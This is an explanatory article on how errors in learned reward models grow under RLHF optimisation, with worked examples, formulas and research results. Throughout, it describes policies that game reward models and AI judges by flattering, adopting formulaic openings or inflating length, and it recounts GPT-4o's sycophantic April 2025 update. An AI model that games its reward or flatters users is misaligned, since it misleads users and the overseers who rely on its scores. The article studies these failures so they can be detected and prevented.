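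If users copy only answers they like, the probability that they copy an answer is the probability that they like it times the probability that they copy an answer they like. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of those, while they like 80% of conversational answers but copy only 5% of those. They then copy 30% of factual answers and 4% of conversational ones. A model that counts every uncopied answer as disliked will predict that users like factual answers far more often, although they actually like conversational answers more often.

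Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates the probability of liking, and the other estimates the probability of acting. For each uncopied answer, the method uses the current estimates to calculate the chance that the user liked it. For a conversational answer with the probabilities above, that chance is 0.8 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.04) = 79%. The first network then trains towards 79% instead of zero, the second receives a similar correction, and the cycle repeats.

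The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets by hiding the explicit ratings and simulating which answers users would have copied. They scored each method by how much of the variation in the hidden ratings it explained, with 1 being perfect.

| Dataset | Uncopied counts as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
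| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A seven-billion-parameter language model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on HarmBench, a safety test, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.84 for the same model trained with the simplest method's rewards.

These results show that the correction works when feedback arises roughly as the researchers assume, but they include no real copying. The proof that the method is unbiased requires correct estimates of the chance that a user liked an uncopied answer, which copying data alone cannot provide. For example, a copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users liked the answer and 50% of those copied it, or that 50% liked it and 60% of those copied it. The method also estimates the chance of acting from the text, not the user, so it does not correct for users who click more than others. It also counts every copy as approval, although the researchers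 acknowledge that people misclick.

### A measured outcome that is not the one wanted

An outcome model can predict the response r perfectly and still mislead developers if r is not what they care about. The error e is then zero, and the problem is the choice of r. More data on r cannot help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal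 based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April. Two days later the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

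This account does not establish that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have played a part". It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after, and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. OpenAI also did not report whether the reward model predicted the clicks accurately. The model may have overrated flattering answers relative to the clicks they would have earned, which would be a prediction error, or users may have clicked thumbs-up on flattery, in which case the predictions were right but the clicks were the wrong target.

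The favourable A/B tests fit the second explanation better, though they don't prove it. Such tests measure real users' responses, so they can reveal when a reward model mispredicts clicks. But OpenAI's tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same kind of short-term response as the new signal. They could not show whether the answers users liked were good for them. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback and test for sycophancy before future releases.

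## Why does optimisation enlarge the errors?

Training a policy on an outcome model's predictions changes which texts the policy writes, whereas using the model only to evaluate a finished policy does not. A text can score highly because readers would like it or because the model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of text more common.

### Picking the highest of several scores

Suppose a language model writes two equally good drafts, and a scoring method independently rates each one either a point too high or a point too low, with equal probability. Each score is right on average. But if a sampler keeps the draft with the higher score, that score is too low only when both scores are, which happens a quarter of the time. The kept score is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Someone who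 always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The curse comes from errors that differ between options. The average overestimate is zero if the two scores always err in the same direction and a full point if they always err in opposite directions. More options also increase the overestimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The winning score is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, because the best option then often scores highest even without a favourable error. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time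 and the average overestimate is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from the 0.22 in their original paper, which came from a simulation error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and a program tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on 600 other questions. The gap fell to 1 to 5 points when the set had 256 questions. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

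Fresh questions help here because each one brings a new answer to check against the truth. An outcome model usually gives a text the same score every time, so scoring the winner again adds no information. Fitting a second model to fresh data removes errors due to chance but not those due to misspecification. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate on past data, past treatments were assigned at random and the analysts split their sample, yet the treatment selected using the model has no benefit. The model is a straight line, and the selected treatment lies where data are sparse and the line fits badly.

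### When the errors are independent noise

In most cases a high score is partly deserved. Suppose that, across the texts a policy writes, the true reward r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ_r², and the model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance σ_e². Then the texts that score s have an average true reward of

E[r | r̂ = s] = μ + [σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²)] × (s − μ).

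The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts. If it is one half, a text that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point above average. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded but not normally distributed.

If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten drafts will on average score 2.18 above the mean, but its true reward will be only 1.09 above. Selecting by true reward would give 1.54. With 100 drafts, the selected draft's average score rises to 3.55 above the mean and its true reward to 1.77. The gap between score and true reward grows from 1.09 to 1.77, but the true reward still improves because a fixed positive fraction of the score's excess over the mean, here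 half, is real on average, however high the score. Independent normal errors therefore reduce the true gains but never reverse them. Gao and colleagues concluded that such errors could not fully explain their experiments, in which the true score rose and then fell.

This reassurance applies to a choice among drafts from one source. A noisy test can still do harm when people use it to decide whether to replace something better than most of the alternatives. Suppose a new instruction is truly 5 points worse than the current one, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. By Hu and Tang's formula, the new instruction wins 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain averages 2.6 points. Such candidates were common in their experiments, where only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

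Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate in this way before choosing. The winner's adjusted estimate is then right on average if the assumed distributions are correct, but Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get those distributions. If all the scores are equally noisy and the drafts come from one source, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the same draft wins with a more modest predicted score.

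### Following the policy as the penalty weakens

The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem shows what happens when the errors are not independent noise. Write t = 1/β, so that t = 0 is the reference policy and a larger t means a weaker penalty. For a single prompt, which we leave out of the notation,

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) exp(t r̂(y)) / Z(t).

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to t. The term t r̂(y) contributes r̂(y), and the term −log Z(t) contributes minus the policy's current average score, −E_t[r̂]. Hence

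dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) × (r̂(y) − E_t[r̂]).

A text becomes more common exactly when its score is above the current average. To find how the average of any quantity f changes, multiply both sides by f(y) and sum over all texts:

dE_t[f]/dt = E_t[f × (r̂ − E_t[r̂])] = Cov_t(f, r̂),

where Cov_t is the covariance over texts from π_t. Putting r, r̂ and e in place of f, and using r̂ = r + e, gives three rates of change:

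| Quantity | Rate of change with t |
|---|---|
| True value | Cov_t(r, r̂) = Var_t(r) + Cov_t(r, e) |
| Predicted value | Var_t(r̂) |
| Overestimate | Cov_t(e, r̂) = Var_t(e) + Cov_t(e, r) |

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same covariances for reweighting prompts instead of answers. With many prompts, the rates for answers are the covariances within each prompt, averaged across prompts.

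The predicted value never falls, because a variance cannot be negative. The true value rises while the policy's current higher-scoring texts tend to be truly better. It falls when they tend to be truly worse, which happens only if the model overrates poor texts or underrates good ones by so much that Cov_t(r, e) drops below −Var_t(r).

Errors that are independent of the true reward under the reference policy stay independent under π_t, because the factor exp(t r̂) splits into exp(t r) times exp(t e). Their covariance with r therefore remains zero, so the true value keeps rising at the rate Var_t(r) while the overestimate grows at the rate Var_t(e). This result also holds for non-normal distributions, provided the errors' tails are light enough for the averages to exist.

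The overestimate does not have to grow. If a model predicts only half of the true difference in reward between any two texts, its error is −r/2 plus a constant, and the overestimate shrinks at the rate Var_t(r)/4. However, a developer who has labels only for the reference policy's texts can measure these rates only at t = 0. A least-squares fit with a free scale and offset makes Cov(e, r̂) zero on its own data, so the overestimate is not growing at t = 0. But the covariance changes as the policy changes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher becomes misleading once optimisation pushes answers past the point where longer is better.

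### The three answers under training

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives ordinary, good and flattering answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, and the model's only mistake is to predict 1.0 for the flattering one. With β = 0.1, t is 10, and the three answers get the weights

0.90 × e⁵ = 133.6, 0.09 × e⁸ = 268.3 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220.3.

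These add up to 622.1, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.215, 0.431 and 0.354. The true value is 0.215 × 0.5 + 0.431 × 0.8 + 0.354 × 0.1 = 0.488. The predicted value replaces the last 0.1 with 1.0 and comes to 0.806. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| β | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.523 | 0.532 |
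| 0.2 | 63.2% | 28.3% | 8.5% | 0.551 | 0.628 |
| 0.1 | 21.5% | 43.1% | 35.4% | 0.488 | 0.806 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 14.1% | 85.5% | 0.200 | 0.970 |

Training helps at first because it replaces ordinary answers mainly with good ones. Good answers start out nine times as common as flattering ones, and the flattering answers' lead of 0.2 in predicted reward only gradually makes up for that. The true value peaks at 0.551 when β is about 0.18. When β is below about 0.12, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one.

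The covariance between predicted and true reward changes sign at the peak. The correlation is +0.57 among the reference policy's answers and −0.50 among those of the policy trained with β = 0.1. The outcome model is the same in both cases, but the mix of answers has changed. The reference policy's answers differ mainly in whether they are ordinary or good, while many of the trained policy's answers are flattering.

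Rescaling the predictions would not remove the peak. Multiplying them by 0.56, the factor that best fits the reference data, has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. That happens to be close to the best setting here, but weakening the penalty from there would still make the model more flattering, just as it did before rescaling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar turning points across many simulated tasks and proposes a rule for stopping before them.

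### Two ways to lose

Let π* be the policy with the highest true value and π̂ the one with the highest plug-in value. Adding and subtracting their plug-in values splits the loss from choosing π̂ into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = −E_π*[e] + E_π̂[e] − (E_π̂[r̂] − E_π*[r̂]).

The first term is how much the model underestimates the best policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the chosen one. The bracketed term is the chosen policy's lead in predicted value, which cannot be negative. Dropping it gives the earlier upper bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy. The split also holds with a KL penalty if each policy's value includes that policy's penalty.

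Without a penalty, the best policy in the example always gives good answers and is worth 0.8, while the policy the model rates highest always flatters and is worth 0.1. There is no underestimate, so the loss of 0.7 is the overestimate of 0.9 minus the lead of 0.2. If the model instead rated flattering answers correctly but predicted only 0.3 for good ones, the policy it rated highest would give ordinary answers, and the loss of 0.3 would be an underestimate of 0.5 minus a lead of 0.2.

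A developer can detect the first mistake by showing the flattering policy's answers to readers, who will rate them 0.1 where the model predicted 1.0. The second mistake is harder to notice because the policy that gives only ordinary answers earns exactly the 0.5 that the model predicted, so the developer can't tell from the ratings that it has stopped writing good answers.

The split also explains why the optimiser's curse holds in general, by an argument Ben-Haim sets out for single options. Neither the loss nor the lead can be negative, so the model must overestimate the chosen policy by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Which policy is truly best does not depend on the model's errors. If those errors average zero over repeated fits, the overestimate of the best policy therefore also averages zero, and the overestimate of the chosen policy averages zero or more.

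### Predicted gains and true gains

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression for the gain in whichever reward the training maximises:

E_t[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] = β × [KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_t)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions in both directions. The identity follows from rearranging the exact solution as r̂ = β log(π_t/π_ref) + β log Z, averaging both sides under π_t and then under π_ref, and subtracting the second average from the first. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain equals σ√(2 KL), which matches the square-root pattern earlier researchers observed.

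In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the two divergences are 1.63 and 1.11. Their sum multiplied by β is 0.274, which equals the rise in predicted value from 0.532 to 0.806. The true value fell by 0.035. The identity holds whether or not r̂ is correct, so exactly optimising the policy raises predicted reward even when the predictions are worthless.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a second formula for the true gain, the covariance between the true reward and the importance weight under the reference policy. They suggest using it to compare reward models before any training, by scoring a sample of the reference policy's texts with a trusted measure. But a rare text can dominate the result. With β = 0.1, the flattering answer has a weight of 35, and a small sample may not include it.

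They also compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same β. In the example, the true reward would have led to a value of 0.700 instead of 0.488. Their formula for this difference contains the factor exp(e/β), and they describe the difference as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The factor does grow this way, but the difference doesn't always, because it is bounded when rewards are bounded. In the example, it can never exceed 0.7.

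Real training does not follow π_t exactly. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a variant of PPO) fell well short. The experiments measured gains in the reward model's own score, not whether the texts had improved.

### A true part and a spurious part

The economist Joshua Gans models an imperfect reward as a mixture. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), the learned reward is

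r̂ = α q + (1 − α) s,

where q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α is the weight on the true part. The true value then changes at the rate α Var_t(q) + (1 − α) Cov_t(q, s). If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, the second term is zero and training still improves the answers, only more slowly. The true value falls only when the spurious feature is strong enough in the worse answers.

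Gans gives an example with α = 0.6:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The starting policy's answers are acceptable 74.3% of the time, and the learned reward is positively correlated with acceptability. But the third answer has the highest learned reward, so as β approaches zero the policy comes to give it every time and acceptance falls to 40%, which is 0.5 below the first answer's rate. The reward model underrates the first answer by 0.28 and overrates the third by 0.24. These errors add up to 0.52, which equals the 0.5 loss plus the third answer's 0.02 lead in learned reward.

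The third answer is rare and its lead is tiny, so acceptance falls only when the penalty is weak. As β decreases, acceptance first rises to about 86%, at a β of roughly 0.035, and drops below its starting level only when β is less than about 0.008. A moderate penalty would have made this flawed reward useful, which fits Gans's advice to penalise more heavily when the reward may be wrong.

Gans also discusses leaving the language model unchanged and selecting among its drafts when a user asks a question. This makes it easier to change the objective later, but it does not protect against a faulty score. Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the top draft whether it leads by 0.02 or by 2. In Gans's example, picking the highest-scoring of 19 or more drafts produces acceptable answers less often than picking one at random.

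## What happens in experiments where the true reward is known?

To see whether training raises or lowers the true reward, researchers have to measure it repeatedly, for policies trained against many different outcome models. People's judgements are noisy and the differences are often small, so each measurement would need many judgements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run. Researchers therefore replace people with a cheaper "gold standard" and treat its scores as the true reward. The gold standard may be a large reward model, a strong AI judge or a program that checks answers. The policy trains only on the outcome model's scores, and the researchers use the gold standard to judge the result.

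These experiments measure the harm caused by differences between the proxy and the gold standard, but they don't test whether the gold standard matches what people want.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO. They ran PPO without a KL penalty. In their tests, adding the penalty had acted much like stopping early.

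The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, they found that two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how fast the gains erode. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Both depend on the proxy and the method. The formulas are empirical fits, and the second cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

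The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance of the peak, as the maximum score.) The curve returns to zero at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

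With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 drafts. With 60,000 drafts the score would still be 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling can therefore pass its peak with little damage, because each further step in d requires so many more drafts.

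Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 drafts, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had, but using sixty times as many drafts raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula in this way, although it also extrapolated well from the early part of each run to the rest.

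Larger proxies produced higher gold scores and a smaller β. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so larger proxies helped only by reducing β, which slowed the erosion of gains. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects the proxy's unreliable predictions on texts unlike those in its training data.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the loss on test pairs at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons brought it down to 0.65.

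The researchers tested only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same gain or the same harm, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

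### Newer models and judges

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with current models. It used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, looked for the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score.

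The 2022 experiments had found no clean rule for how this peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no policy can use them to do better than pick the best of those. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt and K is the policy's KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

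σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More data therefore allows more useful optimisation, but only logarithmically. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. The two logarithmic rules fit this proxy almost equally well, but tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. If the square-root rule holds, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about three-quarters of the gain from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an approximation of the exact KL-penalised solution. They did not train a policy, and because they added data by adding prompts, their smallest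 dataset covered only two prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies on creative writing. The proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Policies were rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

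The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with them reached a lower peak. These policies also lost more afterwards, an average of 130 points by the end of training compared with 60 for those trained with non-reasoning judges. Partway through its own training, one judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time and trained a better policy than its finished version, which agreed 82.3% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test losses withstand optimisation equally well. The newer results give reason not to rely on that finding across different kinds of judge, but they do not show that reasoning causes the problem, because the two kinds were also trained differently.

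In many recent systems, the outcome model is an AI judge that checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about three points, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

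A stronger judge reduced the problem in a similar experiment. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared GPT-4o-mini with a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three models from different companies as the gold standard. Every 25 steps, they took the medical criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three gold judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

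These studies give mixed evidence on the effect of policy size. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, which agrees with the 2022 result. But with a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at step 130 for their largest policy, at about step 320 for the next largest and near the end of training for the two smallest. The larger policies may simply have learned faster, since the number of steps does not measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point.

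### Blind spots that the gold standard shares

A gold model is itself a learned model, and it may overrate the same texts as the proxy. If g is the gold score and e_g = g − r its error, the experiment measures

E_π[g] = V(π) + E_π[e_g]

instead of V(π). As the policy comes to write more of the texts that both models overrate, E_π[e_g] grows and hides part of the damage. The error can also go the other way, if the gold model underrates good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

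Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its score fall while the proxy's score rises. But the judge's error, e_g, may change with the policy, and they concede that their test cannot rule this out.

In one example from the 2022 paper, a gold model makes such a mistake. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 drafts, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model correctly scored lower, at −0.34. But with 30,000 drafts, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real feedback because reward models' errors are correlated.

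Choosing a gold judge from another company or a larger model helps only partly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could learn patterns that also fooled much stronger judges. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the top-rated outputs in one setting began with the same line, so the gold judge was rewarding a formula. A different, larger judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training, and the policy favoured by the gold judge won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

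A gold judge's verdict also depends on its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the policy trained with the better judge when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that the strong judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges with the rubric could all agree and still miss these faults, because the rubric hardly mentioned them.

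Experimenters can avoid the objection for one error by creating that error themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds a bias to an AI judge, so the researchers know exactly what the policy should not be rewarded for. In such experiments covered by *Checking the Checkers*, policies began to exploit six of the eight added biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

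Human judgments would give the most direct answer, and some recent studies include small human checks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators who did not know which model wrote which answer preferred the trained policy to its starting point in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting point in 8.7%. The rest were ties. The majority verdict of four AI judges was 63.3% to 13.3%. The annotators were not experts, but like the AI judges, they favoured the trained policy overall. For *CogEvol* (2026), a system that generates interactive teaching pages, people rated 128 pages from 0 to 5. The automatic reward ranked the pages similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but its scores were higher. When rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25. The developers chose the judge's instructions using the same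 measure of agreement, so the true agreement may be somewhat lower.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their gold judges with human graders and found agreement of about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, roughly as high as the graders' agreement with each other. These checks make it unlikely that strong judges' scores are mostly error. They don't settle the objection, which concerns how the gold standard's error changes during training. Comparing the first policy with one later policy can't reveal a peak between them, and a single agreement score can't be used to check whether judges and people agree less as the policy changes.

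### A learned reward checked against correct answers

Mathematics avoids this problem because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution. Such a verifier may accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but the response's length and tone do not affect its result. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to evaluate policies they had trained on a learned reward.

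The researchers first trained a language model with 4 billion parameters using PPO, with the verifier's verdicts as the reward. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts the reward, and this critic learned from 563,200 checked solutions. They then froze the critic and made its score the only reward. The critic was accurate by the usual standards, scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 96% of the time. But it was biased against longer solutions, which tended to score lower than shorter ones to the same problem with the same verdict.

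An early run used the raw score as the reward, and within 100 steps the policy's solutions became 73% shorter. The gap between the average score and the true share of correct solutions grew from 0.19 to 0.70, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 percentage points.

Li and colleagues therefore estimated how the score changed with length among correct solutions and among incorrect ones, then subtracted the average of the two trends from the score. Four runs used the score directly as a continuous reward, with corrections of different strengths. A correction's strength is how much it typically varies between solutions to the same problem, as a percentage of the gap in score between correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The starting policy scored 21.2%, and ordinary PPO with the verifier peaked at 25.0%.

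| Strength of correction | Change in length | Final accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% shorter | 17.1% | 23.8% |
| 16% | 4% shorter | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| 34% | 13% longer | 19.6% | 25.4% |
| 56% | 34% longer | 16.2% | 29.2% |

Without a correction, the policy wrote shorter solutions. With the strongest correction, it wrote longer ones, until 97% of them hit the length limit. By step 250, a typical solution in that run stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. The critic still ranked that run's correct solutions above its incorrect ones 93% of the time, so a test of ranking accuracy would have given little warning.

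The version that avoided a collapse converted the corrected score into a reward of 1 if it exceeded 0.52 and 0 otherwise. Once a solution is above the threshold, a higher score does not increase the reward, so the policy has less to gain from adjusting its length. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Accuracy over the last ten tests averaged 22.1%, slightly above the starting 21.2% and close to the 22.5% for PPO with the verifier.

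The contrast has several limitations. The test is small, and the continuous runs' first scores ranged from 20.0% to 24.2% although they all started from the same policy. The peak of 29.2% is also the highest of many noisy measurements, and correcting for this optimiser's curse lowers it to 25.7%. There was only one run at each setting, although a variant that computed advantages differently also rose and then fell, from a peak of 28.3% to 15.8%. The fall was also on unseen competition problems. In samples of 256 solutions to the training problems, 43% were correct at the start, 53% at the peak and 50% near the end, so the policy had not become worse than its starting point on those problems.

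The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the thresholded runs used a length correction with a strength of 91%, while no continuous run went above 56%. With a threshold but no length correction, solutions became 20% shorter and accuracy fell by about 4 points in 100 steps. The evidence therefore favours combining the two, at least for this critic. Even with both, the critic's errors continued to matter. The share of solutions that earned the reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct at the start, and about five points above it by step 300.

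## Do better reward models, a KL penalty or deliberate caution prevent the damage?

Most proposed remedies still train on predictions but try to make this safer. Developers can collect more comparisons, remove known biases from the reward model, keep the policy closer to its starting point, or lower the score of texts whose reward is uncertain. Each remedy works under conditions that developers usually can't check from the predictions alone.

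### More comparisons, and caution where they are missing

Larger datasets improved the gold scores in the experiments above, but it also matters which texts people compare. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with four answers and a reward model of exactly the right form. An answer's true reward is the sum of the values of its two features. For illustration, the first feature could be a false claim, which subtracts 1 point, and the second a friendly tone, which adds 0.1.

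| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky choice |
|---|---|---|
| False, friendly | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| False, plain | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| Accurate, plain | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, friendly | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose developers collect n comparisons. In n − 1 of them, people choose between the two false answers, which differ only in tone. As n grows, developers can use these choices to estimate the value of a friendly tone more precisely, but they learn nothing from them about how much a false claim lowers an answer's value. In the remaining comparison, someone chooses between the false plain answer and the accurate plain one. Nobody sees the best answer, so the model must predict its reward from its features.

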